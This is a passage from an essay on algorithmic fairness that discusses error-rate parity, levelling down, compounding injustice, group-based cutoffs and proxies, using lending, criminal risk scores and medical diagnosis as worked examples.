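Long accepts that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of unfairness, but argues that they are not unfair in themselves. Suppose a teacher has two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80 per cent of the Bs are right in both. So 2 of the 20 A papers in section 1 wrongly get a B (10 per cent), compared with 4 of the 10 in section 2 (40 per cent). A student in section 2 who wrongly gets a B can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that the student has no reason to wish to be in section 1, because the teacher would have applied the same standard to the paper there.

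This argument is convincing for discussion sections but less so for race. A student's paper would be the same if he were in a different section, but a Black defendant might have had a shorter arrest record if he had been white. He could then reasonably prefer to be white, although the fault may lie with the police rather than the score.

In Long's other example, which is harder to answer, a court uses COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. The false positive rate would still be higher for Black defendants, and equalizing it would mean raising the cutoff for them and paying fewer of them. Someone who wants equal false positive rates only when a positive decision hurts the disadvantaged group is concerned about the harm rather than the unequal rates themselves.

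Long's own view puts harm first. Let a be the harm of detaining someone who would not have offended, and b the harm of releasing someone who would. By the same arithmetic as the lender's break-even chance, detaining a person whose risk is p is the less harmful choice when

p > a/(a + b)

If wrongful detention and wrongful release do equal harm, the cutoff is 50 per cent. If wrongful detention does one and a half times as much harm to members of one group, their cutoff should be 60 per cent. Long sees many reasons to believe that detention before trial is worse for Black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher cutoff for them. Treating people with equal risks alike would then ignore the difference in harm, so the first premise needs to cover what is at stake for people as well as the evidence about them.

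The resulting cutoffs do not depend on the groups' base rates and would produce parity only by coincidence. In lending, a refusal may do more harm to an applicant with no savings and no other lender, which is a reason to lower the cutoff for such applicants. But a default may also harm them more, which is a reason to raise it. A court or lender would need evidence about these harms, but the available studies of lending mostly measure the lender's profit.

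### Error ratios, equal care and matched pairs

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives. A decision-maker who risks false positives more readily in one group than in another may be weighing people's interests unequally. For COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate among Black defendants, but about half the false negative rate among white defendants. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King hold that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they too treat unequal error ratios as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not.

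Hellman presents an unequal ratio as a sign of unfairness, not as unfairness itself, because the ratio also depends on base rates. In the worked example, the lender counts a default as four times as bad as a missed good loan for everyone. Yet with one cutoff, it refuses 2.9 good borrowers in group A for every defaulter it approves, and 9 in group B. Seen alone, these figures could wrongly suggest that it cares less about good borrowers in B. A more direct test of unequal care is whether the riskiest borrowers the lender accepts in each group are equally risky.

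Seth Lazar and Jake Stone focus on how well a model works for each group. They argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the modeller could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. They call their approach situated predictive justice because the reasons for concern come from a group's actual circumstances and would not apply to randomly formed groups. Credit scores seem to be an example, since they are noisier for minorities. On this view, the lender first needs a better score, and could still use one cutoff with it.

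Fabian Beigang proposes comparing matched pairs, people from the two groups who are alike in everything except the trait in question. Among such pairs, predictive parity and equalized odds can both hold. Matching the applicants in the worked example by band gives 700 pairs. The lender approves 57 per cent of each group in these pairs, with identical error rates, so the single cutoff passes every test. But the matching discards 300 people from each group, and those people account for the whole difference between the groups. Critics add that race and sex partly consist of the kinds of differences that matching removes. If being Black in America includes being more likely to be stopped by the police, two people with the same arrest record may differ in more than race.

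### Levelling down

Demographic parity also faces a difficulty as an account of fairness. Thomsen illustrates it in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* with a hospital that uses an algorithm to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. Malignant tumours are fatal without treatment, and the treatment has very bad side effects. Among majority patients, 50 per cent of tumours are malignant, compared with 20 per cent among minority patients. A perfect algorithm would diagnose cancer at those rates and so violate parity. Equalizing the rates at 20 per cent would leave 30 of every 100 majority patients with an untreated malignant tumour, while equalizing them at 50 per cent would mean treating 30 of every 100 minority patients for a cancer they do not have.

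Either change makes some people worse off and benefits nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. Thomsen thinks there is no moral reason to level down, and so concludes that a lack of parity cannot be what makes a decision wrong. Requiring equal accuracy has the same problem in a second case, where the algorithm is right for 99 per cent of majority patients and 95 per cent of minority patients. If the hospital can't improve the lower figure, it can equalize the two only by misdiagnosing more majority patients.

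Some egalitarians accept that levelling down makes things better in one respect, because the result is more equal. Thomsen answers that they are talking about how well people's whole lives go, while parity concerns only how often people get a certain label. Parity can also be achieved by changing either group's rate, even if that makes a disadvantaged group worse off, which an egalitarian would object to.

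The hospital differs from a bank because every patient wants a correct diagnosis, whereas most loan applicants want approval whether or not the score supports it. Thomsen similarly contrasts the hospital with a parole board, since every prisoner wants to be rated low-risk. A lender that reaches parity by lowering B's cutoff gives more people a loan, so it is not levelling down. The levelling-down objection still counts against parity as a definition of fairness, because raising A's cutoff also satisfies the definition but helps nobody.

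Parity may still be useful as evidence. Thomsen agrees that if two groups have the same base rate, unequal classification rates suggest that the algorithm is misclassifying people in at least one of them. Hedden accepts that a violated criterion can be initial evidence that a score relies on group membership or on a proxy for it. This evidence is weak if the base rates clearly differ, and weaker still if one group's applicants are harder to predict.

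Others may want parity, or something close to it, as a social goal. Hedden compares this to a city that charges drivers to reduce congestion but worries about the effect on the poor. The city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, rather than use one policy for both goals. Similarly, a government could leave credit scores unchanged and reduce inequality by other means, though Hedden concedes that those means may not be politically feasible. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) attributes the apparent dilemma to considering only the moment of decision, and recommends reducing both the disparities that precede it and the harm to people who receive unfavorable decisions.

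A goal, unlike a definition, can be partly met. If the lender in the worked example approved half of B's 70 per cent band, 150 more people would get loans, 105 of them would repay, and the lender would give up 75 units instead of 150. B's approval rate would be 55 per cent against A's 70. That is still unfair by the standard of parity, but it may be the better choice for someone whose aim is more lending to B.

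## Whether the cause of the group difference changes what is fair

People who want more lending to group B usually have a view about why fewer of its members would repay. The records may be wrong, or the difference may be real, and a real difference may or may not come from injustice. These causes support different uses of the sensitive attribute, and a single gap can have several causes.

| Source of the gap | Use of the attribute it supports | More direct remedy |
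|---|---|---|
| Errors in the recorded outcome | Predictive, if someone knows the size of the error in each group | Record or choose a better outcome |
| Errors in the predictors | Predictive | Find better predictors |
| A real difference due to injustice | Corrective, if any | End the injustice or compensate its victims |
| A real difference with another cause | Corrective, but not on grounds of past injustice | Reduce the disadvantage itself |

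### Errors in the records

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups commit a crime after release. The police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and three-quarters in the second. The records then show reoffending rates of 20 and 30 per cent. A score built on these records can be perfectly calibrated for arrests, and no check against the same records will reveal that the police caught a larger share of offenders in one group.

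A court that knew what share of offenders the police miss in each group could convert the risk of arrest into the risk of crime. An arrest risk of 30 per cent would mean a 60 per cent risk of crime in the first group and 40 per cent in the second. The conversion uses group membership, but only to predict crime more accurately, and it helps the heavily policed group. But the court would need evidence from outside the arrest records, such as surveys of victims. It may be easier to predict something that depends less on policing, such as arrests for violent crime. Mayson (2018) argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that data distorted in this way cannot justify state coercion at all.

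An outcome can also be recorded accurately but be a poor choice of what to predict. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that decides whom to help by predicting future health costs. The hospital will favour patients who use more care, who are disproportionately white, over others who are just as sick. The direct remedy is to predict illness instead.

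Errors in the predictors are easier to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes managers who call women unreliable for absences they would overlook in men. An employer that relies on these managers' references will underrate women. If it keeps accurate attendance records, it will notice that women are more reliable than men with the same references, and it can use sex to correct its estimates. But if it measures success by the reviews of equally biased managers, it will not detect the error.

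This kind of error does not explain the gap in American credit scores, because those scores overrate Black borrowers on average. Noisy records do, however, make good borrowers harder to identify.

### Real differences

Discrimination by employers can lower people's incomes and make loans harder for them to repay. The lender's records are then correct, and group membership may add nothing to a prediction based on them. If so, the only reason left to use group membership is to correct for the discrimination, which needs a moral argument because the lender has not misjudged anyone.

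Real differences can also arise without wrongdoing. Young adults, for example, have had less time to save. An argument from past injustice doesn't support lowering their cutoff, though concern for people who have little might.

### Two stories that fit the same data

Hardt and colleagues show that lenders cannot identify the cause of a gap between groups from the group, the score and the outcome alone. They construct two scenarios for how these variables are related. In both, the group, A, is 1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half. The outcome, Y, is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default.

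In the first story, the chance of repaying depends directly on the group:

P(Y = 1 | A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2A))

This is 88 per cent in group 1 and 12 per cent in group −1. The lender also sees the applicant's financial record, X, which equals Y plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. Among people who repay, and among people who default, the record doesn't depend on the group.

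Before the lender looks at the record, the log-odds of repayment are 2A. A record of X adds 2X, the logarithm of how much more likely that record is for someone who repays than for someone who doesn't. The total is 2(A + X), so the best score is S = A + X, and a person with score S repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2S)). This score profiles people by group. The lender might not need to ask for the group, because a feature such as a great-great-grandfather's profession could reveal it.

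In the second story, the group affects wealth, W, and repayment depends only on wealth:

P(Y = 1 | W) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2W))

The best score is now S = W. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of wealth within each group to match the distribution of A + X in the first story. Each group then has the same size and the same distribution of scores in both stories, and people with a given score repay at the same rate in both. These three facts determine the joint distribution of group, score and outcome, so it is also the same.

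Consider two applicants:

| | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, S | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Chance of repaying | 95% | 27% |
| Best score under equalized odds, S − A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first story, these two people have identical financial records, and the lender rates them differently only because of their group. In the second, one is wealthier than the other, and the lender gives equally wealthy people the same score. Subtracting A removes the profiling in the first story. In the second, it lowers the scores of people in group 1 and raises those of equally wealthy people in group −1, so it uses group membership as a corrective.

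No statistical test on the group, the score and the outcome can distinguish the two stories, because the data would be the same in both. In both stories, S violates equalized odds but satisfies calibration. It also violates demographic parity in both, since a cutoff at an even chance of repayment would approve 92 per cent of group 1 and 8 per cent of group −1.

Adding the features to the data doesn't show which causal story is true either. In a dataset with all of them, wealth could equal A + X for every applicant, and both stories would still fit. The lender has to know what the features mean and which of them affect the others. An experiment that gave money to applicants chosen by lottery could help, because the recipients would repay more often in the second story but not in the first, where wealth has no effect on repayment. But that result would not explain why one group was poorer to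 begin with, which is a question about history.

Hardt and colleagues think the correction is reasonable even in the second story, because the score is more strongly correlated with the group than repayment is (0.83 versus 0.76 in their example). As with equal opportunity, the correction moves the cost of uncertainty to the lender.

### Assuming equality or trusting the data

When the data cannot show what caused a group difference, people often rely on assumptions. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on (the construct space) from what anyone can record (the observed space). A college might care about an applicant's perseverance but have only the applicant's survey answers about it. The paper calls a decision rule fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar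 decisions.

One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that recording people's qualities hardly changes how far apart they are:

|true distance − recorded distance| ≤ ε

for every pair of people and some small ε, such as 0.01. A lender that treats similar-looking applicants alike then also treats truly similar applicants alike. On this assumption, adjusting decisions to reach demographic parity is unfair, because the lender has to treat similar people differently.

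The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the true qualities have the same distribution in each group. Any gap in the records must then come from how the qualities were recorded, and demographic parity removes its effect on the groups' approval rates. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states both assumptions in terms of outcomes. Under "we're all equal", the true outcome is independent of the group, while under the other assumption it equals the recorded outcome. In the arrest example, "we're all equal" is correct, and a court that trusts the records will treat the heavily policed group too harshly.

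Both assumptions can be wrong at once. If 40 per cent of the first group and 45 per cent of the second reoffended, and the police caught the same shares of offenders as before, the records would show 20 and 34 per cent. The recorded gap of 14 points would overstate the true gap of 5, and requiring parity would mean treating the true gap as zero.

It is hard to argue that groups repay loans at equal rates, because lenders observe missed payments much more directly than courts observe crime. Groups are more plausibly equal in some underlying trait, such as how reliably people would repay if they all had the same income. But borrowers repay from the income they have, so equality in that trait does not prevent defaults. Someone who wants parity on this basis has to explain why a lender should act as if incomes were equal.

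### Compounding injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, offers such an explanation. One of Hellman's examples is Darnell, who earns less than he otherwise would because employers discriminated against him. He applies for a loan to buy a house, and the lender considers refusing him. The argument runs as follows:

1. Darnell has suffered an injustice.
2. His low income and poor credit history are effects of that injustice.
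3. The lender would refuse him because of these effects.
4. The refusal would add to the harm, since he would have no loan as well as low pay.
5. Anyone who worsens the harm of an injustice by acting on the injustice or its immediate effects bears some responsibility for the added harm, and so has a moral reason not to act that way.

The lender therefore has a reason to approve Darnell, although other reasons may outweigh it. Hellman accepts that the argument may help only applicants who fall slightly short. In the worked example, a reason strong enough to justify a loan in the 70 per cent band may be too weak in the 50 per cent band, where the average loss is three times as large.

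A lender rarely knows whether the second premise is true of a particular applicant. Hellman replies that the lender should act on the best evidence it has, and that the reason to avoid compounding injustice is stronger when injustice is more likely to have caused the low income. The third premise limits the argument to people who act because of the injustice or its effects. Eidelson recounts Hellman's example of an entrepreneur who opens a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery. The new shop adds to the competitor's losses, but it compounds the injustice of the robbery only if the entrepreneur opened it because of the robbery or the resulting weakness.

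The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which Hellman supports with the case of Amy, whose partner abused her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more. Many people feel that the insurer should hesitate, even though its prediction is correct.

Better prediction does not solve the problem. If Darnell's lender used health, marital status and credit history instead of income, discrimination might have affected all three.

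The argument also applies to using group membership to make predictions. If women earn less because of discrimination, Hellman thinks a lender should not use sex to predict repayment, however accurate the prediction. This could explain why someone might accept lower risk scores for women with criminal records but reject higher cutoffs for Black borrowers. The higher cutoffs would probably add to the effects of an injustice against Black borrowers, whereas the men whose risk scores rise when sex is taken into account have not usually suffered an injustice because of their sex.

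### Eidelson's doubts

Suppose two applicants have the same low income and the same chance of repaying, one because of discrimination and the other because a flood destroyed their business. If the lender has as much reason to help the second as the first, compounding injustice is not what matters. Eidelson suspects that much of the appeal of Hellman's examples comes from a simpler principle, that we should avoid making things worse for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. That principle applies whether or not their trouble began with a wrong, and whatever the lender's reason for refusing them.

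Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen takes a similar view in the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness' *Abstracts* (2020). In one example, women take longer parental leave because of unjust pressure, and employers prefer men for that reason. Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that many such cases involve some wrong, but doubts that there is a separate duty not to compound injustice. A duty not to make unjustly disadvantaged people worse off would cover nearly the same cases.

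Eidelson also describes a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. This person has suffered little racial injustice, so the decision compounds no earlier injustice, yet it seems as troubling as Hellman's cases. Eidelson thinks this is because profiting from an unjust pattern can express acceptance of it.

Hellman leaves open whether lenders also have a reason to avoid compounding misfortune, but is more confident that they have a reason to avoid compounding injustice. If misfortune counts equally, the cause of a real difference matters much less, and the two views are nearly the same. Hellman's view remains distinctive only if Darnell has a complaint that the flood victim lacks. Some people will think he does, because the lender is extending the effects of a wrong done to him into another part of his life.

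### Inequality along group lines

Eidelson's own argument does not depend on the past. He argues that inequality along lines of race or sex causes harm that equally large inequality without that pattern would not, and that accurate selection tends to reproduce the pattern. He concludes that institutions have a reason to select differently even when they judge everyone correctly.

For the first step, Eidelson describes several ways such a pattern does harm. One is the self-fulfilling belief described earlier, in which people who expect employers to turn them away have less reason to train. Where friends and neighbours mostly belong to the same group, one person's bad luck also leaves the others with fewer contacts and resources. And if the group is stigmatised, the public may respond to its problems with blame instead of help. Eidelson contrasts the harsher American response to crack cocaine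 in Black communities with the response to opioids in white ones.

The second step would hold even if the lender could predict perfectly who would repay. Imperfect prediction makes the effect larger, because applicants who would repay are harder to identify in a disadvantaged group. In the worked example, group B makes up 47 per cent of the people who would repay but only 36 per cent of those the lender approves.

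Eidelson's case for reducing the pattern would be just as strong if the same pattern had arisen without injustice. It therefore covers some rules that Hellman's does not. For example, a minimum height for prison guards excludes more women than men, but injustice did not cause the difference in height.

Eidelson's argument supports lowering B's cutoff only as far as the additional loans do B good overall. Eidelson considers a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria, after which many of the new borrowers default and lose their homes. If that leaves their group worse off, the concern about patterned inequality favours the original criteria, even though they produce a wider gap in approvals.

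### Who should bear the cost

Darnell's lender did not discriminate against him, so it may ask why it should pay. Hellman agrees that the lender is less responsible than whoever committed the original injustice, but points out that it chooses its own criteria and knows the conditions in which it applies them. The cost is a more serious problem, because an insurer that alone charged abused women the normal price could lose its other customers to cheaper rivals. Hellman therefore suggests a law that binds every insurer, which would spread the cost over all customers, and cites a count of 42 American states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

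If a lender spreads the cost of parity across all its borrowers, the group the policy is meant to help pays part of it. In the worked example, reaching parity by lowering B's cutoff costs 150 units. Borrowers would repay 1,205 of the loans, so the lender could recover the cost by charging about 0.12 units more on each, assuming the higher price changed nobody's behaviour. Members of B would hold 570 of those loans and so would pay 47 per cent of the cost. A public subsidy could avoid this.

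Eidelson's argument fits a public subsidy better than Hellman's does. If patterned inequality harms society as a whole, the only obvious reason for lenders to pay to reduce it is that their decisions help to maintain it. How much anyone should pay is also a political question. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, objects that technical definitions of fairness can hide this choice, because no neutral method determines how strong a correction should be.

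### Why the group and not the individual

A poor applicant in group A may have had a harder life than an applicant in group B who is equally likely to repay. Lowering the cutoff only for group B helps only the applicant in group B.

Hellman's view offers a limited defence of this. On that view, a person's claim depends on whether they suffered an injustice, and group membership is only evidence of that. A lender that can find better evidence about the individual should use it. Someone in A whose low income results from unjustly poor schools would then have the same claim as Darnell.

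Eidelson defends the focus on groups because helping other people who are just as badly off, though it may be equally kind, does not weaken the pattern that causes the additional harm. Eidelson admits that some of these people will get no comparable help. In the worked example, if the lender approves everyone in the 70 per cent band, it treats people alike when they have the same chance of repaying, but it loses 250 units instead of 150 and leaves a 20-point gap between the groups.

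Neither policy reaches the applicants in the 50 per cent band. Someone concerned mainly with the worst off might prefer the lender to keep its single cutoff and give them the 150 units. Eidelson similarly argues that the poorest people an employer could help usually lack the qualifications to gain from a change in hiring rules. The objection is strong if the money would go to the worst off, but a lender that keeps its single cutoff is more likely to keep the money than give it away.

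### Whether credit is the right instrument

A loan does not replace lost wages, because Darnell would have to repay it with interest, and default could leave him worse off. Narayanan describes fairness corrections in such settings as "a bandage for a bandage", because the algorithm may already distract from the need for deeper reform. Green proposes looking beyond the moment of decision, which in lending would mean, for example, raising incomes and making people less dependent on loans. Mayson similarly argues that courts should, where they can, respond to real risk with support instead of restraint.

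The main reply is that unequal access to credit also helps perpetuate disadvantage. A family that cannot get a mortgage may miss the chance to build wealth, and its children may start with less. A lender cannot reform schools or employers, but it controls its own criteria. This reply works best for loans that usually leave the borrower better off. It is much weaker for borrowers who are likely to default. Even if they are poor because of injustice and have a claim to help, a loan may not be the help they need.

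Hellman also recommends looking for other information that predicts repayment with less disadvantage to groups that have suffered injustice. If lenders can find it without losing much accuracy, they can avoid most of this dispute. If they cannot, Hellman takes this as a sign that accurate prediction risks compounding a great deal of injustice. That inference also needs evidence about causes, because useful predictors can be linked to a group for reasons that involve no injustice.

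## Whether deciding by group membership is wrong in itself

Someone can agree that group B should get more loans and still object to how the lender provides them. In the worked example, the lender reaches parity by approving B's 300 applicants in the 70 per cent band while rejecting A's 200 applicants in the same band, who are just as likely to repay. Patty and Penn treat any such difference in cutoffs as discrimination between the groups, because the same score can qualify a member of one group but not a member of the other.

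Members of lower-scoring groups can have the same complaint. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, reports that many fields of medicine use diagnostic formulas that include race and make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. The lender with noisy scores had reason to require 675 points from A and 690 from B, so it would approve an applicant from A with 680 and refuse one from B with the same score. A lender that used only base rates refused everyone in B.

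These lenders would have to explain their refusals differently. The lender with noisy scores can tell the applicant from B that 680 probably overstates their true score. The lender that lowers B's cutoff cannot give the applicant from A a reason of this kind, because it agrees that the two applicants are equally likely to repay and treats them differently for another purpose. If the wrong is in drawing conclusions about a person from their group, only a rule that uses the group to predict can be wrong in this way.

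### Judging people by statistics

In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) describes employers who hesitate to promote women because they notice that more women than men leave promising careers for family reasons. A woman who has never thought of leaving might object that she should not be judged by her group.

Employers and lenders probably cannot avoid generalising about people entirely. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that almost every judgement about a person applies a generalisation, even when it looks individual. A missed payment counts against a borrower only because people who miss payments tend to default. *What It Means to Respect Individuality* (Liu and Liang, 2020) gives the example of someone who calls another person "sweetie". This is evidence of a relationship only because people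 who talk that way are usually couples.

If judging people by statistics were wrong in itself, a single cutoff would be wrong too, since most of the people a lender refuses at a score of 70 per cent would have repaid. Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen also point out that equality sometimes requires treating everyone the same despite their individual differences, which is the opposite of what the woman in Hinsch's example asks for.

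Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed a more modest standard, under which a decision-maker treats someone as an individual if it uses all the relevant information reasonably available to it, statistical or not. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, test this on the case of Parker, a college's head of admissions, who sees the name Muhammad on an application, associates it with a racial group that has a higher crime rate, and discards the application after a brief look. Parker fails the standard because Parker could have read the rest of the CV. But a lender that ignores an applicant's group also fails it if the group helps to predict repayment.

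Eidelson objects that this turns a particular way of mistreating a person into a general duty to be careful with evidence. His *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) argues instead that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they partly shape their own lives. Respecting them means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of their choices and leaving room for them to choose differently in future. Someone with a criminal record who has plainly reformed has grounds to complain if a licensing board considers only the record.

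On Eidelson's account, respecting people does not require ignoring their race, and sometimes requires considering it. Suppose a graduate school treats the number of mentors an applicant has had as a sign of intellectual drive. Professors are more likely to answer white men who ask for guidance, so the same number of mentors shows more drive in a Black woman than in a white man. An admissions committee that ignores race and sex will underrate the woman's drive.

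Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is quite the right idea, because unjustly locking someone up disrespects their autonomy without necessarily ignoring their individuality. They would instead require decision-makers to take notice of people as agents with their own beliefs and intentions. For a loan application, this requirement probably differs little from Eidelson's account, since under both the lender should consider the applicant's own conduct. A credit record is imperfect evidence of that conduct, because medical debt may show only that someone fell ill.

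The lender that uses base rates alone fails all of these standards, because it ignores what each applicant has done. The lender that requires 690 points from B and 675 from A meets them, provided it also considers the rest of the file. The lender that lowers B's cutoff meets them too, because it draws no conclusion about anybody from their group. Anyone who thinks the higher cutoff for B is wrong therefore needs a reason other than these standards.

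### Demeaning people

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argues that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans some of them, meaning that it treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it expresses in its society, not only on the decision-maker's intent. Ordering Black passengers to the back of a bus demeaned them because of the history and customs surrounding the order. Ordering passengers with odd-numbered tickets to the back would annoy them but not demean them.

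If B is a group that people have long regarded as unreliable, a higher cutoff for its members repeats the insult, even if the lender's statistics are correct. A lower cutoff for B does not express a low opinion of A, but it might demean B by suggesting that its members cannot meet the ordinary standard. The law professor Stephen Carter has described the pain of being told that he was good enough for a top law school only because he was black. A lower cutoff for a loan is probably less hurtful than a lower standard for admission, because people don't usually take pride in a credit score, but that is a guess about how borrowers would feel.

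Eidelson distinguishes disrespect that depends on social convention from disrespect that doesn't. Contempt for a group is disrespectful in any society. But because racial distinctions have so often accompanied contempt, people may come to see every racial distinction as disrespectful, even a harmless one. This is a reason for police to avoid even accurate racial profiling, which is likely to hurt people deeply whatever the officers think of them.

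A convention this broad has a drawback if it also rules out measures that would reduce inequality. People can sometimes suspend such a convention by explaining themselves. For example, checking a phone during a meeting isn't rude if the person said at the start that they might have to check for an urgent message, and the others believe them. A lender could publish its reasons for a lower cutoff, although an applicant from A might not believe them. Eidelson concludes that if courts enforce a ban on all racial distinctions because people find such distinctions disrespectful, the courts should do so with regret and avoid strengthening the convention.

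Hellman's account is less persuasive when nobody knows about the rule. Suppose the higher cutoff for B is hidden in a model's code, and refused applicants receive a standard letter. Hellman could reply that a secret insult is still an insult. But most people would want to know how many loans members of B were refused because of the higher cutoff, which is a question about harm rather than insult.

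### Harming people

In *Born Free and Equal?*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that wrongful discrimination is wrong mainly because of its harmful effects. In the worked example, the lender that refuses all of B takes loans away from 400 people who would have qualified under a single cutoff, 360 of whom would have repaid. The lender that lowers B's cutoff takes loans away from nobody, because the 200 applicants from A whom it refuses in the 70 per cent band would also have been refused under a single cutoff.

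Their only complaint is therefore that others in the same position were luckier. That may be a real complaint, but it is weaker than that of the 300 people who lose their loans when the lender raises A's cutoff. Applicants to a college with a fixed number of places also have a stronger complaint, because every extra student from one group displaces someone from another. On a harm account, the two routes to parity therefore differ morally, although both use the applicant's group in the same way. The account also counts the harm to the 90 additional borrowers from B who default.

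How much a refusal hurts also depends on what other lenders do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bank whose data happen to contain several borrowers named Jamila who all defaulted, so its model gives the next Jamila a lower score for no good reason. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that this arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself, but becomes one if every other bank uses the same model and Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. Hinsch takes a similar view of employers who refuse to hire women. If only one employer does this, a rejected woman can easily find work elsewhere. Hinsch thinks this employer acts badly, but that the specific wrong of discrimination arises only when many others do the same.

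Some people will find that conclusion too lenient. Suppose a sexist employer rejects a woman, who soon finds a better job and is glad she did. The employer has done her no lasting harm, but she can still resent how it treated her. Eidelson (2015) holds that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it disrespects a person. Harm seems to explain most of what matters in lending, where decisions are numerous and impersonal, but it does not explain every case.

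### Anti-classification and anti-subordination

Some people think the applicant from A has a complaint simply because the rule names their group, even if nobody has misjudged, insulted or harmed them. On the anti-classification view, often called colour-blindness, institutions should not sort people by race at all, whoever benefits. Many of its supporters would say the same about sex. On this view, the higher cutoff and the lower cutoff for B are wrong for the same reason.

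One argument that deciding by group membership is wrong in itself is that people do not choose their race. But they also do not choose their age or whether they fall ill, and a credit score can reflect both. Supporters more often appeal to individuality, and American judges have repeatedly written that the government must treat citizens as individuals and "not as simply components" of a racial group. Eidelson thinks the word "simply" hides a gap in this argument, because a decision-maker can consider both a person's race and what they have done, just as a passenger can use a bus driver to get across town without treating the driver merely as a means.

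The best argument for anti-classification may be that institutions cannot always be trusted to judge whether their purpose in using race is good. They have often defended harmful racial distinctions as reasonable or even kind. A ban is simple, outsiders can check compliance fairly easily, and officials do not have to decide which groups deserve help. But a ban with no exceptions also blocks good uses of group membership, such as sex-specific risk scores that correct an overestimate of women's risk. And if the ban is only a precaution, an applicant who loses out because of a well-justified correction has not been personally wronged.

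The legal scholar Owen Fiss proposed the main alternative in *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (1976). On this view, now known as anti-subordination, the law should oppose practices that keep a social group in an inferior position, whether or not those practices name the group. It explains why discrimination laws mention race and sex but not eye colour, why a higher cutoff for a disadvantaged group is worse than a lower one, and why a neutral rule can be as bad as one that names the group.

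Hinsch objects that anti-subordination comes close to explaining discrimination as the wrongful treatment of people who suffer discrimination, because judging a group's position unjust already requires a standard for unjust treatment. Hinsch adds that scoring models can sort people into narrow, unnamed groups whose members may get unfair scores without any history of subordination.

The circularity seems avoidable, because slavery and legal segregation were unjust by standards that have nothing to do with credit scores. The problem of nameless groups is more serious, but a harm account can deal with it. If every lender refuses someone because of an unusual combination of traits, that person has been harmed, even if no one has a name for the group.

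Anti-subordination also gives only limited support to demographic parity. In the American credit records described earlier, Asian individuals had a higher average score than White individuals. To equalize approval rates across groups, a lender would probably have to set a lower cutoff for White applicants than for Asian ones. This is arithmetically the same kind of correction as a lower cutoff for Black applicants. But White Americans are not a subordinated group, and Asian Americans have suffered a good deal of discrimination, so it is hard to justify the lower cutoff for White applicants on anti-subordination grounds.

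Of these accounts, therefore, only anti-classification treats exclusion and correction as morally alike. Under the others, the difference depends on facts about the groups and the effects of the rule, not on whether a cutoff is raised or lowered. If the lender has no good reason to help B in particular, a lower cutoff for B is favouritism, and the applicants from A in the same band are right to object.

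### When a neutral feature is a proxy

Hinsch thinks that removing group membership from the model is futile, because almost any dataset rich enough to be useful contains features that let a model re-identify the groups. Removing it can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In Hinsch's example, women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average but pay the same for insurance where the insurer may not consider sex.

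Whether a group-blind rule avoids the wrong depends on when a neutral feature counts as a proxy for the group. In the earlier example of the town with a river, 80 per cent of group A lives in the west and 80 per cent of group B in the east. Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's address. In the first version of the town, repayment depends on group, not address. In the second, it depends on address, not group, perhaps because there are fewer jobs in the east.

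| Share who repay | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| A, living in the west | 82.5% | 84% |
| A, living in the east | 82.5% | 70% |
| B, living in the west | 72% | 84% |
| B, living in the east | 72% | 70% |
| Everyone in the west | 80.4% | 84% |
| Everyone in the east | 74.1% | 70% |

With a break-even chance of 80 per cent, the lender approves applicants from the west and refuses those from the east in both towns. It therefore approves 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B in each town.

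One test for a proxy is statistical fit, meaning how closely the people with the feature match the members of the group. By this test, the address has the same status in both towns. But the fit can be close in one direction and not in the other. Suppose a hiring model marks down graduates of certain women's colleges. Nearly everyone it marks down is a woman, but most women did not attend those colleges and are unaffected. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex. Almost all veterans were men, but non-veterans included many men as well as women. It is also not obvious how close the fit must be, or whether an 80 per cent match would be enough.

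Another test asks where the feature gets its predictive power. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz call a feature a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the group. In symbols, with Z for the address, the address adds nothing once the lender knows the group:

P(Y = 1 | Z, A) = P(Y = 1 | A)

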